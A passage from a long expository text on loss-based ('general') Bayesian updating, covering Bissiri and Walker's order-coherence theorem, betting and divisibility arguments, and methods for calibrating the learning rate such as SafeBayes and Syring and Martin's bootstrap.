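With the chi-squared penalty, the analyst who updates in two steps favours 1 over 0, although both values had the same prior probability and fit the two observations equally well. The same preference appears without the zeros in the table. If we halve all the losses, every probability stays positive, but updating in two steps gives (0.417, 0.444, 0.139) and updating in one gives (0.444, 0.444, 0.111).

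Bissiri and Walker value order coherence partly because it lets an analyst add information that did not come from a random sample. Suppose an expert says that θ is close to 0, and the analyst represents this by the loss ½θ². If her beliefs after seeing some data are normal with mean 2 and variance 1, the expert's remark changes them to normal with mean 1 and variance 1/2. She would have reached the same beliefs if the expert had spoken before the data arrived. Bissiri and Walker say that a Bayesian has no framework for a remark that comes after the data. That seems too strong to me, since a Bayesian could judge how likely the expert would be to make the remark at each value of θ and express that judgement as exp(−½θ²).

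### Why the penalty must be Kullback–Leibler

The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler penalties both belong to the family of g-divergences, which have the form

D(ν, π) = sum over θ of π(θ) g(ν(θ)/π(θ)),

where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. The choice g(t) = t log t gives Kullback–Leibler, and g(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the half chi-squared penalty. Bissiri and Walker proved that the only g-divergences that make the update order coherent are positive multiples of Kullback–Leibler. Bissiri and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that assumes g is differentiable.

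We need only consider two values of θ. Let p₀ be the prior probability of the first value, p₁ its probability after one observation, and p₂ its probability after two. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the loss of the second value minus the loss of the first on observations 1 and 2.

1. At the minimum, the derivative of the total loss is zero. For the first observation this gives g′(p₁/p₀) − g′((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = Δ₁.
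2. The same condition for the second observation, with p₁ now serving as the prior, gives g′(p₂/p₁) − g′((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) = Δ₂.
3. Order coherence requires that updating on both observations at once also leads to p₂, so g′(p₂/p₀) − g′((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₀)) = Δ₁ + Δ₂. The left side of this equation must therefore equal the sum of the left sides of the first two.
4. The losses can be anything, so this must hold for all p₀, p₁ and p₂ strictly between 0 and 1. Set p₁ = x p₀ and p₂ = xy p₀, and let p₀ shrink to zero. The ratios that involve the second value all approach 1, which leaves g′(xy) − g′(1) = [g′(x) − g′(1)] + [g′(y) − g′(1)].
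5. The function g′(t) − g′(1) thus turns products into sums. It is also continuous, so it must be k log t for some constant k.
6. Integrating gives g(t) = k t log t + c(t − 1) for some constant c. The second part adds nothing to the divergence, because ν and π both sum to 1, so D(ν, π) = k × KL(ν, π). If k were zero there would be no penalty and in general no unique minimiser, and convexity rules out negative k.

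Step 4 fails for the half chi-squared penalty. There, g′(t) − g′(1) = t − 1, which is 3 at t = 4 and 1 at t = 2, and 3 is not 1 + 1.

With the penalty k × KL, the minimiser is proportional to π(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/k), so 1/k is the learning rate η. (Bissiri and Walker's theorem has k in the exponent, but the minimisation gives 1/k.) The update is order coherent for every positive η, so the analyst can't use order coherence to choose η.

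### What the theorem assumes

The proof of uniqueness depends on these conditions:

- The new belief distribution minimises expected loss plus a g-divergence from the current distribution, with the same g at every stage.
- The losses are additive, meaning that the loss from two pieces of information is the sum of their separate losses.
- Order coherence holds for every prior, every sequence of information and every loss for which a minimiser exists.
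- There are at least two possible values of θ, and the minimiser is unique.
- In the short proof, g is differentiable. The longer proof derives this from the other conditions.

Bissiri and Walker must also show that no probability reaches 0 or 1, because the derivative need not be zero at those values. Suppose the median is either 0 or 3, with prior probabilities of 1/2, and the analyst uses the half chi-squared penalty. If she observes 3 first, she becomes certain that the median is 3, and a later observation of 0 can't change her mind. If she observes 0 first, she becomes certain that the median is 0. If she updates on both observations at once, each probability stays at 1/2. Order coherence for every loss therefore rules out any g that lets a finite loss reduce a positive probability to 0.

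The restriction to g-divergences is also necessary. Consider the penalty that adds up ν(θ)/π(θ) − log(ν(θ)/π(θ)) − 1 over θ. It is not a g-divergence, because it doesn't weight the terms by π(θ). Its minimiser satisfies

1/ν(θ) = 1/π(θ) + ℓ(θ, x) + constant,

with the constant chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Losses add up in this formula just as they do in the exponential one, so the update is order coherent for every finite loss. In the median example it gives (0.390, 0.390, 0.219), in two steps or in one.

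This update fails a different requirement, that the result should not depend on the order in which the analyst uses her information. Suppose she sees the observation 0 and learns that the median is not 2. Her probability for a median of 0 is 0.592 if she updates on the observation first and 0.618 if she rules out 2 first. The exponential formula gives 0.731 in either order.

Bissiri and colleagues also prove uniqueness without using divergences, by assuming order coherence and four other conditions. Restricting the prior to a set of values and then updating must give the same result as updating and then restricting. Raising the loss on a set of values must lower the probability of that set. A constant loss must leave beliefs unchanged, and adding a constant to any loss must make no difference. When θ has three possible values, only the exponential formula meets all five conditions, and they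 leave the scale of the loss free. Bissiri and colleagues say the argument extends easily to a countably infinite set of values but needs more work for a general set.

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) identifies what each condition contributes in a parallel result for possibility functions, which rate hypotheses on a scale whose highest value is 1. Order coherence makes losses add in the exponent. The restriction condition ensures that the comparison between two values doesn't depend on the losses of other values. Without it, an update can be order coherent but not exponential. The condition on larger losses only rules out a negative learning rate. McAlinn and Takanashi reach a similar conclusion about preferences. One of their axioms selects Kullback–Leibler from a broad class of entropy-based penalties, and outside that class they regard it as a modelling choice.

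Other reasonable requirements lead to a different penalty. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) studies a person who learns a constraint on her probabilities and adopts the closest distribution that satisfies it. Suppose her probabilities for three events are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and she learns that the first event is at least as likely as the second. If this news must not change the third event's probability, she should move to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Within a family that includes the chi-squared distance, only the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, ν), meets this requirement. Minimising KL(ν, π) instead raises the third probability to 0.505. The reversed divergence is not order coherent as a penalty. In the median example it gives (0.441, 0.469, 0.090) in two steps and (0.440, 0.440, 0.121) in one.

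Additivity can also fail, as it does in one of Bissiri and colleagues' examples. Their loss for grouping states measures distances from each group's average, which they calculate from the data. Suppose two items have values 0 and 2, and the question is whether they belong to one group or two. If we calculate the loss for each item separately, each is at distance zero from its own average, so the loss is zero under both hypotheses and the probabilities don't change. If we calculate it for both items together, the loss is 2 if they form one group and 0 if they form two. With prior probabilities of 1/2 and η = 1, the probability of one group then falls to 0.119. The formula still gives an answer for the complete data, but it isn't order coherent for data that arrive in batches.

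*Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* weakens the additivity condition. One example relates human papillomavirus infection to cervical cancer in 13 populations. The model for infections is trustworthy, but the model for cancer cases is doubtful. A "cut" analysis therefore estimates infection rates from the infection data alone and uses the cancer data only for the link between infection and cancer. The loss for this analysis depends on the analyst's current beliefs, so it is not additive in the simple sense. But if she calculates each batch's loss using her beliefs when it arrives, the losses add up to the loss for all the data at once. The paper proves that the exponential formula is then order coherent.

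### Earlier uses of the formula

Other researchers used the exponential formula before Bissiri and colleagues derived it from coherence. In econometrics, Victor Chernozhukov and Han Hong (2003) proposed estimators they called quasi-Bayesian. Economists often estimate a parameter by minimising a criterion that isn't a likelihood and may have many local minima. Chernozhukov and Hong put the criterion in the exponent, drew parameter values from the resulting distribution, and used the average of the draws as the estimate. They judged the method by its performance over repeated samples.

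Machine-learning theorists arrived at the formula through PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which Tong Zhang (2006) and Olivier Catoni (2007) did much to develop. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that there are n independent observations. Fix a distribution π and a number λ > 0 before seeing them. One standard bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution ν satisfies

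expected loss on new data ≤ average loss on the sample + [KL(ν, π) + log(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n),

where both losses are averages over ν. Choosing ν to make the right side as small as possible is the minimisation proved above, and the answer is the exponential formula with η = λ/n. The bound holds for any π fixed in advance, whether or not anyone believes it.

Bissiri and colleagues accept that PAC-Bayes methods give the same formula, but argue that minimising an upper bound on error does not justify treating the result as an updated belief. Their own justification depends on order coherence and the assumption that a belief distribution can be chosen by minimising a loss.

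## What order coherence does and does not guarantee

Order coherence leads to the exponential formula but does not determine the learning rate η. An update can therefore be order coherent and still produce odds that a gambler can beat.

The coin shows this when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and η = 1/2. Starting from a prior of 0.5, the observer moves to 0.620 for A after a 1 and to 0.348 after a 0. A 1 followed by a 0 takes her to 0.466, whether she processes the tosses in turn or together. But suppose a gambler buys a ticket on A from her after a 1 and sells her one after a 0. His expected gains are

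E(A) = 0.8 × 0.380 − 0.2 × 0.652 = 0.17,

E(B) = −0.3 × 0.620 + 0.7 × 0.348 = 0.06.

Her odds fail expected-loss coherence, as they would for every η other than 1, because the ratio of her two odds is (28/3)^η instead of 28/3. If she also prices A at 50 cents before the toss and announces her rule, the Lewis–Teller bookmaker can take 5.9 cents from her for certain.

### Passing the betting test without order coherence

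A rule can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the observer uses a prior of 0.5 for A when she has one toss to analyse and 0.2 when she has two. For each number of tosses, her odds are the posterior of a proper prior, so no gambler who bets only after that number of tosses can expect to profit under both hypotheses. Yet her probability for A is 0.727 after a single 1 and 0.640 after two 1s, whereas two Bayesian updates from 0.5 would give 0.877.

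A bookmaker who trades with her twice can exploit this by selling her a ticket on A after the first toss and buying it back after the second.

| First toss | She pays | He buys back if the second toss is 1 | He buys back if the second toss is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 cents | 64.0 cents | 16.0 cents |
| 0 | 22.2 cents | 16.0 cents | 2.0 cents |

She loses at least 6 cents whatever happens.

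Even a rule that passes both tests can lose money. Suppose the observer updates by Bayes' rule but also halves the odds on A at every toss. This is a loss-based update that adds a loss of log 2 to A each time, so it is order coherent. After n tosses her odds are the posterior of a prior whose odds on A are 1 to 2ⁿ, so they pass the betting test at every n. She can still lose money because she priced A at 0.5 before the tosses and will price it at 0.571 after a 1, where conditioning requires 0.727.

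| Rule | Order coherence | Expected-loss coherence at each number of tosses | Sure-loss coherence, with A priced at 0.5 beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the prior of 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use η = 1/2 | Yes | No | No |
| Change the prior with the number of tosses | No | Yes | No |
| Halve the odds on A at every toss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignore the tosses | Yes | No | No |

Dynamic consistency gives the same results as the last column, because it also requires an expected-utility maximiser to condition on her original prior.

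### Betting without a trusted model

The gambler's expected gains depend on the chances 0.8 and 0.3, so an analyst who uses a loss function because she has no model can reply that nobody can calculate such gains against her. Bissiri and colleagues accept that Bayes' rule is the rational update for someone who knows the family of distributions behind the data, but this analyst doesn't know it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes a related point about ordinary Bayesians. If a statistician knows that her model is false, her priors are "not really her beliefs", so a betting argument gives her less reason to update by Bayes' rule.

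This defence protects her from the two bets against η = 1/2 only if she takes seriously the possibility that the two coins are much more alike than her model implies. The bets still gain on average whenever the chance of a 1 is above about 0.63 under A and below about 0.36 under B. An observer who is unsure whether A's chance is 0.7 or 0.9, and whether B's is 0.2 or 0.35, is therefore still exposed to them.

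A gambler can sometimes profit from an analyst's beliefs without a model of the data. Suppose the analyst of the previous section estimates a town's median income from five people, using the loss |θ − x| in dollars with η = 1 and a flat prior. For any continuous distribution of incomes, the population median lies between the second-smallest and second-largest of five random incomes with probability 20/32, or 62.5%, which is the chance that two or three of five fair coins land heads. But when the incomes are thousands of dollars apart, her distribution puts almost all its probability within a few dollars of the middle one. She will therefore pay nearly $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the median lies between the second-smallest and second-largest incomes, and the gambler who sells it gains about 37 cents a round on average.

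If she measures the five incomes from the earlier example in units of $10,000 instead, her price falls to 84 cents. Her update is order coherent in either unit.

### When a loss-based update is conditioning under some model

McAlinn and Takanashi ask when a loss-based update is also an ordinary Bayesian posterior. Their theorem is that it matches conditioning under some likelihood p(x; θ), with the same prior, if and only if

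ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/η) log p(x; θ) + c(x),

where c(x) may depend on the data but not on θ. The proof is short. If the two posteriors agree for every x, then exp(−ηℓ(θ, x)) and p(x; θ) must be proportional as functions of θ, and the constant of proportionality can depend only on x. Taking logarithms gives the formula, and the same steps work in reverse.

One proposed test, meant to be easier to apply, is to sum exp(−ηℓ(θ, x)) over all possible x, or integrate it for continuous data, and to count the update as Bayesian only if the total is the same for every θ. A constant total is sufficient, because dividing exp(−ηℓ(θ, x)) by it gives a likelihood. But it isn't necessary, because the loss can include a term c(x) that depends only on the data, and this term can make the total vary with θ without changing the update.

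Take ordinary Bayesian updating on the coin and add log 2 to the loss of both hypotheses whenever the coin lands 1. The posteriors don't change, since the extra factor of 1/2 cancels. The totals, however, become 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85 for B, so the test would classify Bayes' rule as non-Bayesian. The correct condition is that there are positive weights a(x) for which

sum over x of a(x) × exp(−ηℓ(θ, x)) = 1 at every θ.

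The update with η = 1/2 fails the published test because the unweighted totals are 1.342 for A and 1.384 for B. It passes the corrected test because weights of 0.774 for a 1 and 0.689 for a 0 make both totals equal 1. The weighted values describe a different coin, which lands 1 with chance 0.692 under A and 0.424 under B. Anyone who believes in that coin and starts from 0.5 will move by Bayes' rule to 0.620 after a 1 or 0.348 after a 0, exactly as the η = 1/2 update does. With two hypotheses, an observer who uses η = 1/2 therefore updates like a Bayesian who thinks the coin's chances under A and B are closer together than the stated model implies.

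This equivalence fails when a third hypothesis is added. If the coin may also be fair, the same weights give that hypothesis a total of 1.034, and no other weights work for all three hypotheses.

In one of McAlinn and Takanashi's examples, no weights exist either. The loss for a standard deviation σ is y²/(2σ²), the normal model's loss without its log σ term. For every non-zero y, exp(−ηy²/(2σ²)) rises with σ, so a weighted total over y also rises with σ and can equal 1 for at most one σ.

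Matching some model is a weak requirement if the model may include results that never occur. Suppose a model of the three-hypothesis coin gives 1 and 0 each half the square root of their original probability, and assigns the missing probability, about 0.3 under each hypothesis, to the coin's landing on its edge. Conditioning in this model reproduces the η = 1/2 update after a 1 and after a 0. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a working paper, finds that in finite problems, requiring an update to be Bayesian under some possibly wrong model places essentially no restriction on posteriors, provided that the prior gives every state positive probability. Coherence depends on whether the analyst accepts the model, since she has no reason to post odds based on a model she doesn't believe.

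### Reading the result as a randomised decision

When the theorem's condition fails, McAlinn and Takanashi read the new distribution as a decision posterior, a rule for choosing θ at random. The prior becomes a baseline rule, and the analyst trades expected loss against a penalty for moving away from it. They impose four axioms on her preferences among distributions:

- She can rank all distributions, and her ranking is transitive and continuous.
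- She prefers a lower expected loss, other things being equal.
- Updating on two independent batches of data in turn gives the same preferences as updating on both together.
- If a problem splits into unrelated parts, with separate baselines and losses that add, her best distribution splits in the same way.

They also assume that she minimises expected loss plus a penalty, and that the penalty is a g-divergence, the family that Bissiri and Walker considered. Within this family, only the Kullback–Leibler penalty satisfies the fourth axiom, because the penalty for two unrelated problems must be the sum of the separate penalties.

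Suppose she moves from a baseline of 1/2 to 3/4 on each of two unrelated yes-or-no questions. The half chi-squared penalty is 0.125 for each question but 0.281 for the pair, so the penalty for moving on one question depends on how far she moves on the other. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is 0.131 for each and 0.262 for the pair. This proof does not use the third axiom, order coherence, whereas Bissiri and Walker's proof depends on it.

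The second axiom needs the qualification "other things being equal." In the earlier median example, putting all the probability on 0 had the lowest expected loss, and without a penalty the analyst would always do something similar. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that under the usual axioms of expected utility, a spread-out distribution is never the unique best choice. Those axioms make the value of a random choice the average of the values of its outcomes, so it can't exceed the value of the best one.

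In the coin example, randomising makes the observer wrong more often. Suppose she must guess A or B, and she guesses A with probability 0.620 after a 1 and 0.348 after a 0. She is then wrong 43% of the time under either hypothesis. If she always guesses the hypothesis that the toss favours, she is wrong 20% of the time under A and 30% under B. Randomising makes sense only if she values closeness to the baseline for its own sake, and in many problems it's hard to see why she would.

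This reading answers the gambler, because a person who treats 0.620 as part of a decision rule never offered it as a price. But she can no longer say that A is 62% probable. *General Bayesian Policy Learning*, which derives a distribution over decision rules from a squared-error loss, allows both readings by interpreting that distribution in two ways, one using a working normal model and the other based on decision theory.

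### The normalising constant and the likelihood principle

Bayesians compare two models by the ratio of their marginal probabilities m(x), called the Bayes factor. The exponential formula has a constant in place of m(x),

Z(x) = sum over θ of π(θ) exp(−ηℓ(θ, x)),

and some analysts use it in the same way. McAlinn and Takanashi object that adding c(x) to the loss multiplies Z(x) by exp(−ηc(x)) and leaves the posterior unchanged.

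They illustrate this with empirical likelihood, a method that gives each of n observations a weight and scores θ by the largest product of weights compatible with it. Some statisticians multiply each weight by n first and others don't. With 100 observations and η = 1, this choice changes Z(x) by a factor of 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, so two analysts with identical posteriors can reach opposite conclusions about a model.

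The objection is decisive when each model has its own loss function, but weaker when one loss function scores both models, such as the squared error of two regression equations on the same data. Any c(x) then multiplies both constants equally and cancels from their ratio, though the ratio still depends on η.

Subtracting the lowest achievable loss within each model would fix c(x) but would also remove the information about which model fits better. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing forecasts instead, by predicting each observation from the earlier ones and scoring the predictions with a proper scoring rule. This requires a predictive distribution, which an analyst who cares only about a median may not have. She can judge each estimate by its distance from the next income, the loss she originally chose.

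For decision posteriors, McAlinn and Takanashi replace the likelihood principle with a "loss principle". On a natural reading, two data sets should lead to the same update if their losses differ only by a term that doesn't involve θ. If the analyst scores θ by its squared distance from each result and keeps η the same, seven successes and three failures then have the same effect in a fixed design as in a sequential one. So the update still doesn't depend on the stopping rule, though no likelihood is involved.

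They similarly warn against concluding that observations are exchangeable because their summed losses don't depend on order. Exchangeability is the judgement that sequences differing only in order are equally probable, and an analyst without a model hasn't assigned probabilities to sequences.

### Bayes' rule after a re-coding of beliefs

The economist Martin Cripps studied order coherence for people who do know the chances of each result. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, calls an updating rule divisible if breaking a body of evidence into parts, and updating on each in turn, never changes the final beliefs. He adds three axioms. Results that are equally probable under every hypothesis leave beliefs alone, the names of results don't matter, and each possible belief can be reached by exactly one strength of evidence. He proves that every such rule has three steps:

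1. Convert the current belief into a "shadow" belief with a fixed one-to-one function F.
2. Update the shadow belief by Bayes' rule.
3. Convert the result back with the inverse of F.

The axioms imply the likelihood principle. Suppose one result of an experiment is equally probable under every hypothesis. Learning that this result did not occur changes no beliefs, but it scales up the probabilities of the other results by the same factor under every hypothesis. Multiplying the likelihoods by a common factor therefore can't affect the update, so with two hypotheses the update depends on the data only through the likelihood ratio.

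We can label each belief with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that moves a belief of 1/2 to it. Divisibility means that evidence with log ratio y moves the belief labelled z to the one labelled z + y. Bayesian log odds change in the same way, so the labels serve as the shadow beliefs.

For η = 1/2, F squares the odds. If the observer's odds on A are 4, her shadow odds are 16. A toss of 1 multiplies the shadow odds by 8/3, and taking the square root gives new odds of 6.53, which is 4 × √(8/3). Economists have long used this formula to describe people who react too little to evidence. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) notes the irony that statisticians propose what behavioural economists class as an error as protection against a wrong model. When the loss is a multiple of the negative log-likelihood, Cripps's class also includes the order-coherent rule from the previous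 section that adds the loss to the reciprocal of each probability.

If F is continuous and leaves certainty unchanged, a person who uses a divisible rule will, like a Bayesian, converge on the true hypothesis when she samples repeatedly from a known experiment that can tell the hypotheses apart. Her beliefs converge because her shadow beliefs do. Without the condition on certainty, an order-coherent rule can be absurd. If F swaps the probabilities of A and B, for example, a toss of 1 lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.273, and the observer becomes ever more confident of the wrong hypothesis.

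### The martingale requirement

Cripps then adds a requirement that today's belief equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which mathematicians call the martingale property. The observer with η = 1/2 violates it, since

0.55 × 0.620 + 0.45 × 0.348 = 0.498,

and her present belief is 0.5. She expects, very slightly, to become less confident of A.

The 2018 draft proves that any continuous rule satisfying the four axioms and the martingale requirement must be Bayes' rule. The proof is short when there are two hypotheses.

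1. Consider an experiment that reveals the truth. The shadow belief becomes certain, so the final beliefs, q₁ if A is true and q₂ if B is true, don't depend on p. The requirement p = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₂ must hold for every p, which forces q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0.
2. Next consider an experiment that, if A is true, produces a proof of A with probability t, and otherwise produces nothing. The proof raises the belief to 1. If q is the belief when no proof appears, then p = pt + (1 − pt) q, so q = p(1 − t)/(1 − pt). This is the Bayesian answer.
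3. The absence of a proof has a likelihood ratio of 1 − t. Only the ratio matters, so all evidence with that ratio must have the Bayesian effect. Varying t covers every ratio below 1, and exchanging A and B covers the rest.

Neither divisibility nor the martingale requirement is enough alone. Larry Epstein, Jawwad Noor and Alvaro Sandroni (2010) proposed a rule that moves only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian one. An observer who moves halfway goes from 0.5 to 0.614 after a 1 and to 0.361 after a 0. Her expected belief stays at exactly 0.5, so the rule satisfies the martingale requirement. But the rule is not divisible, because she ends at 0.463 after a 1 then a 0, at 0.481 after a 0 then a 1, and at 0.466 if she updates on both at once. A gambler can also beat her odds. The rule that ignores all evidence meets both requirements, and only the axiom that every belief be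 reachable excludes it.

A revised draft, Cripps (2020), also titled *Divisible Updating*, weakens the martingale requirement. The present belief need only be some weighted average of the possible later ones, so that the person can't foresee a change in a particular direction. With two hypotheses this rules out little. For example, a present belief of 0.5 meets the requirement if the possible later beliefs are 0.348 and 0.620. With three or more hypotheses, Cripps proves that Bayes' rule is the only divisible, continuous rule that respects certainty and meets the requirement.

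A joint model with only the two real results exists exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with positive weights. In the three-hypothesis coin example, the observer with η = 1/2 starts from 1/3 each and moves to (0.416, 0.255, 0.329) for A, B and the fair coin after a 1, and to (0.225, 0.420, 0.355) after a 0. To average back to 1/3, the first distribution needs a weight of 0.567 for A but 0.525 for B. No single weight works, for the same reason that no substitute coin reproduced her update. With three or more hypotheses, a person whose divisible rule meets Cripps's other conditions and always matches some model of the results that can occur must therefore be conditioning on the real model.

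## Setting the learning rate

An analyst who updates with a loss function must choose the learning rate η. In a statistical model, the scale of the log-likelihood is already fixed, because the probabilities f(x; θ) must sum to 1 over the possible data at every θ, and halving the log-likelihood would break that. A loss has no such constraint, so |θ − x| and 2|θ − x| are both valid losses that target the median, yet doubling the loss changes the analyst's beliefs exactly as doubling η would. Order coherence doesn't determine η either, since the formula of Bissiri and colleagues satisfies it for every fixed η. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore count η as part of the decision problem that the analyst must specify.

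A poorly chosen learning rate η makes an analyst too confident or too cautious. Suppose she wants to estimate a population's mean and uses the loss ½(θ − x)² with a flat prior. After n observations, her beliefs are normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/(ηn). The sample mean varies from sample to sample with variance ψ²/n, where ψ² is the population variance. If ψ² = 4 and η = 1, her 95% intervals contain the true mean only 67% of the time. Setting η = 1/4 raises this percentage, called the coverage, to 95%.

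### What happens when the data choose the rate

The population variance is usually unknown, so the obvious remedy is to estimate it and set η to one over the estimate. Suppose the analyst starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and estimates the population variance by the average squared deviation from the sample mean. Her first two observations, 0 and 2, give η = 1. The next two, −2 and 4, give η = 1/9 on their own. All four together give η = 1/5.

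| Analysis | Rate for first block | Rate for second block | Mean of beliefs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block only | 1 | – | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Then the second, at its own rate | 1 | 1/9 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| Then the second, at the rate from all four | 1 | 1/5 | 0.706 | 0.294 |
| Both blocks at once | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.444 | 0.556 |

The second block shows that the population is more variable than the first block suggested, so she gave the first block too much weight. But the formula only adds new losses to her current beliefs and can't reduce the weight of old losses. To get the answer in the last row, she has to go back to her original prior and all the data. Order coherence fails because her current belief distribution no longer contains everything she needs.

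She could instead estimate η from a pilot sample and keep it fixed. Order coherence would then hold for all later data, but in this example she would have to keep η = 1.

### Matching the information in one observation

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, compare two experiments about the same parameter. In the first, the model is true and the analyst uses ordinary Bayes. In the second, the data come from the real population and she raises the likelihood to the power η. They choose η so that she expects to gain as much information from a single observation in the second experiment as in the first.

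They measure information by Δ(x), the squared slope of log f(x; θ) averaged over the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies every slope by η, and therefore the information by η². Equating the two experiments gives

η = √(average of Δ(x) under the fitted model / average of Δ(x) in the observed data).

If the model is true, this estimate approaches 1 as data accumulate. In one illustration, Holmes and Walker fitted a Poisson model, in which the variance must equal the mean, to 1,000 counts from a distribution with mean 3.33 and variance 14.44. With their prior, the formula gives η ≈ 0.68, but correct coverage would require η = 3.33/14.44 ≈ 0.23. In large samples, 95% intervals cover the true mean about 74% of the time at η = 0.68, compared with 65% at η = 1.

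The formula falls short because Δ(x) also depends on the prior's spread. In the example with ψ² = 4, a prior with variance 100 centred on the true mean gives η = √(101/104) ≈ 0.985. A vague enough prior brings the rate close to 1 no matter how variable the data are.

### Matching a bootstrap

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, point out that the earlier method can't handle losses in general, because it needs an experiment in which the right rate is already known. They compare the analyst's beliefs with a simulation that needs neither a prior nor a learning rate:

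1. Give the n observations random weights that sum to 1, with every set of weights equally likely.
2. Find the θ with the smallest weighted loss.
3. Repeat many times and collect the values of θ.

In large samples, the collected values vary about as much as the estimate would vary between real samples, even if no model is correct. Let J be the average second derivative of the loss at the target and I the average squared first derivative. With one parameter, the simulated values have variance I/(J²n) and the loss-based beliefs have variance 1/(ηJn), so the two agree when η = J/I. With several parameters, I and J are matrices, and Lyddon and colleagues match total information:

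η = tr(J I⁻¹ J) / tr(J),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Doubling the loss doubles J and quadruples I, so η halves and the beliefs stay the same. The analyst of median incomes would therefore get the same beliefs whatever units she used, but she would first have to smooth the kink in |θ − x|, because the formula uses second derivatives. Lyddon and colleagues do this for a kinked loss from machine learning.

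### Calibrating the coverage directly

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, adjust η until 95% credible regions, which hold 95% of the belief distribution, also have 95% coverage. Since the true distribution is unknown, they treat the observed data as if they were the population:

1. Draw many new samples of size n from the data, with replacement.
2. Using the current η, compute a 95% credible region from each new sample.
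3. Count how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Raise η if the proportion is above 95%, lower it if the proportion is below, and repeat until it is close to 95%.

In one example, they applied the algorithm to a simplified likelihood that greatly overstates the evidence because it treats all pairs of observations as independent. The algorithm returned η = 0.015.

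A single learning rate can't correct every error in a belief distribution. Suppose the analyst estimates two unrelated means in populations with variances 1 and 4, and her loss is half the sum of the two squared distances between observation and mean. The right learning rate is η = 1 for the first mean and η = 1/4 for the second. In large samples, her 95% regions have the following coverage.

| Rate | Interval for first mean | Interval for second mean | Joint region |
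|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% | 72% |
| 0.625 (Lyddon and colleagues) | 99% | 78% | 85% |
| 0.36 (Syring and Martin) | 99.9% | 90% | 95% |

Syring and Martin accept that their regions will generally be too wide in some direction. They also say that, in large samples, the calibrated rate does not depend on the chosen level, which is true with one parameter or when a single rate would correct every parameter. Here the rate is calibrated for only one region at one level, and a joint 50% region needs a different η, about 0.46.

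### SafeBayes

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen chose η by how well the updated beliefs predict. Their method, SafeBayes, takes the observations in order and finds the η that minimises

sum over i of E[−log f(xᵢ; θ)],

where E averages over the beliefs about θ that the analyst would hold after the first i − 1 observations, using that η. The usual Bayesian score averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards.

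Suppose a model allows only chances of 0.2 and 0.8 for a coin that is in fact fair. Someone who gives the two hypotheses equal weight predicts each toss with probability 1/2 and has a logarithmic loss of 0.693. Either hypothesis alone has an average loss of 0.916. Her usual score is therefore better if she stays undecided between the two bad hypotheses than if she settles on one. SafeBayes computes the logarithmic loss of each hypothesis separately and then averages them, so its score is 0.916 in both cases.

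*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* shows experimentally that this difference can matter in ordinary regression. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four covariates, plus noise. The analyst considered models with 0 to 50 covariates, so the correct formula for the average outcome was among them. Her only mistake was to assume that the noise had the same variance at every data point. A fair coin flip decided whether each data point had covariates and an outcome that were all exactly zero, or random covariates and noise with variance 1/20.

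The zero points lie exactly on the true line, but over 30 runs ordinary Bayes still favoured models with far too many covariates. Until about 100 observations, its average squared prediction error was about three times the best achievable. It took longer to recover with up to 100 covariates. It did very well when the noise was constant.

The cause is the same as with the fair coin. Ordinary Bayes mixed many complicated models, which let it predict the zero points very precisely, and this gain in logarithmic score outweighed its poor predictions elsewhere. After about 90 observations in one run, it had outscored the best single model by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the analyst's model and prior were right.

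SafeBayes chose rates below 1 and soon settled on four covariates. It needed about twice as many observations as in the constant-noise experiment to reach the same error, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In a related experiment with powers of a single input as covariates, it chose a rate η of about 0.4.

Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by the usual Bayesian score, but η stayed close to 1 and this did not fix the predictions. They admit that the experiment was "very 'evilly chosen'" and that whether real data behave this way needs further study. SafeBayes has a convergence theorem, but the theorem requires bounded ratios between the model's densities and covers only the average of all the belief distributions held so far. Because SafeBayes predicts each observation from the earlier ones, reordering the data can change the η it chooses.

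### Wu and Martin's comparison

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested all four methods on the same simulated data. In its hardest regression problem, the model assumed constant noise, but the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the lowest 5% of values of one covariate, 1 for the highest 5%, and 0.1 in between. The table gives the average learning rate and the coverage of 95% regions for the four coefficients, over 1,000 data sets of each size.

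| Method | Rate, n = 100 | Coverage | Rate, n = 400 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

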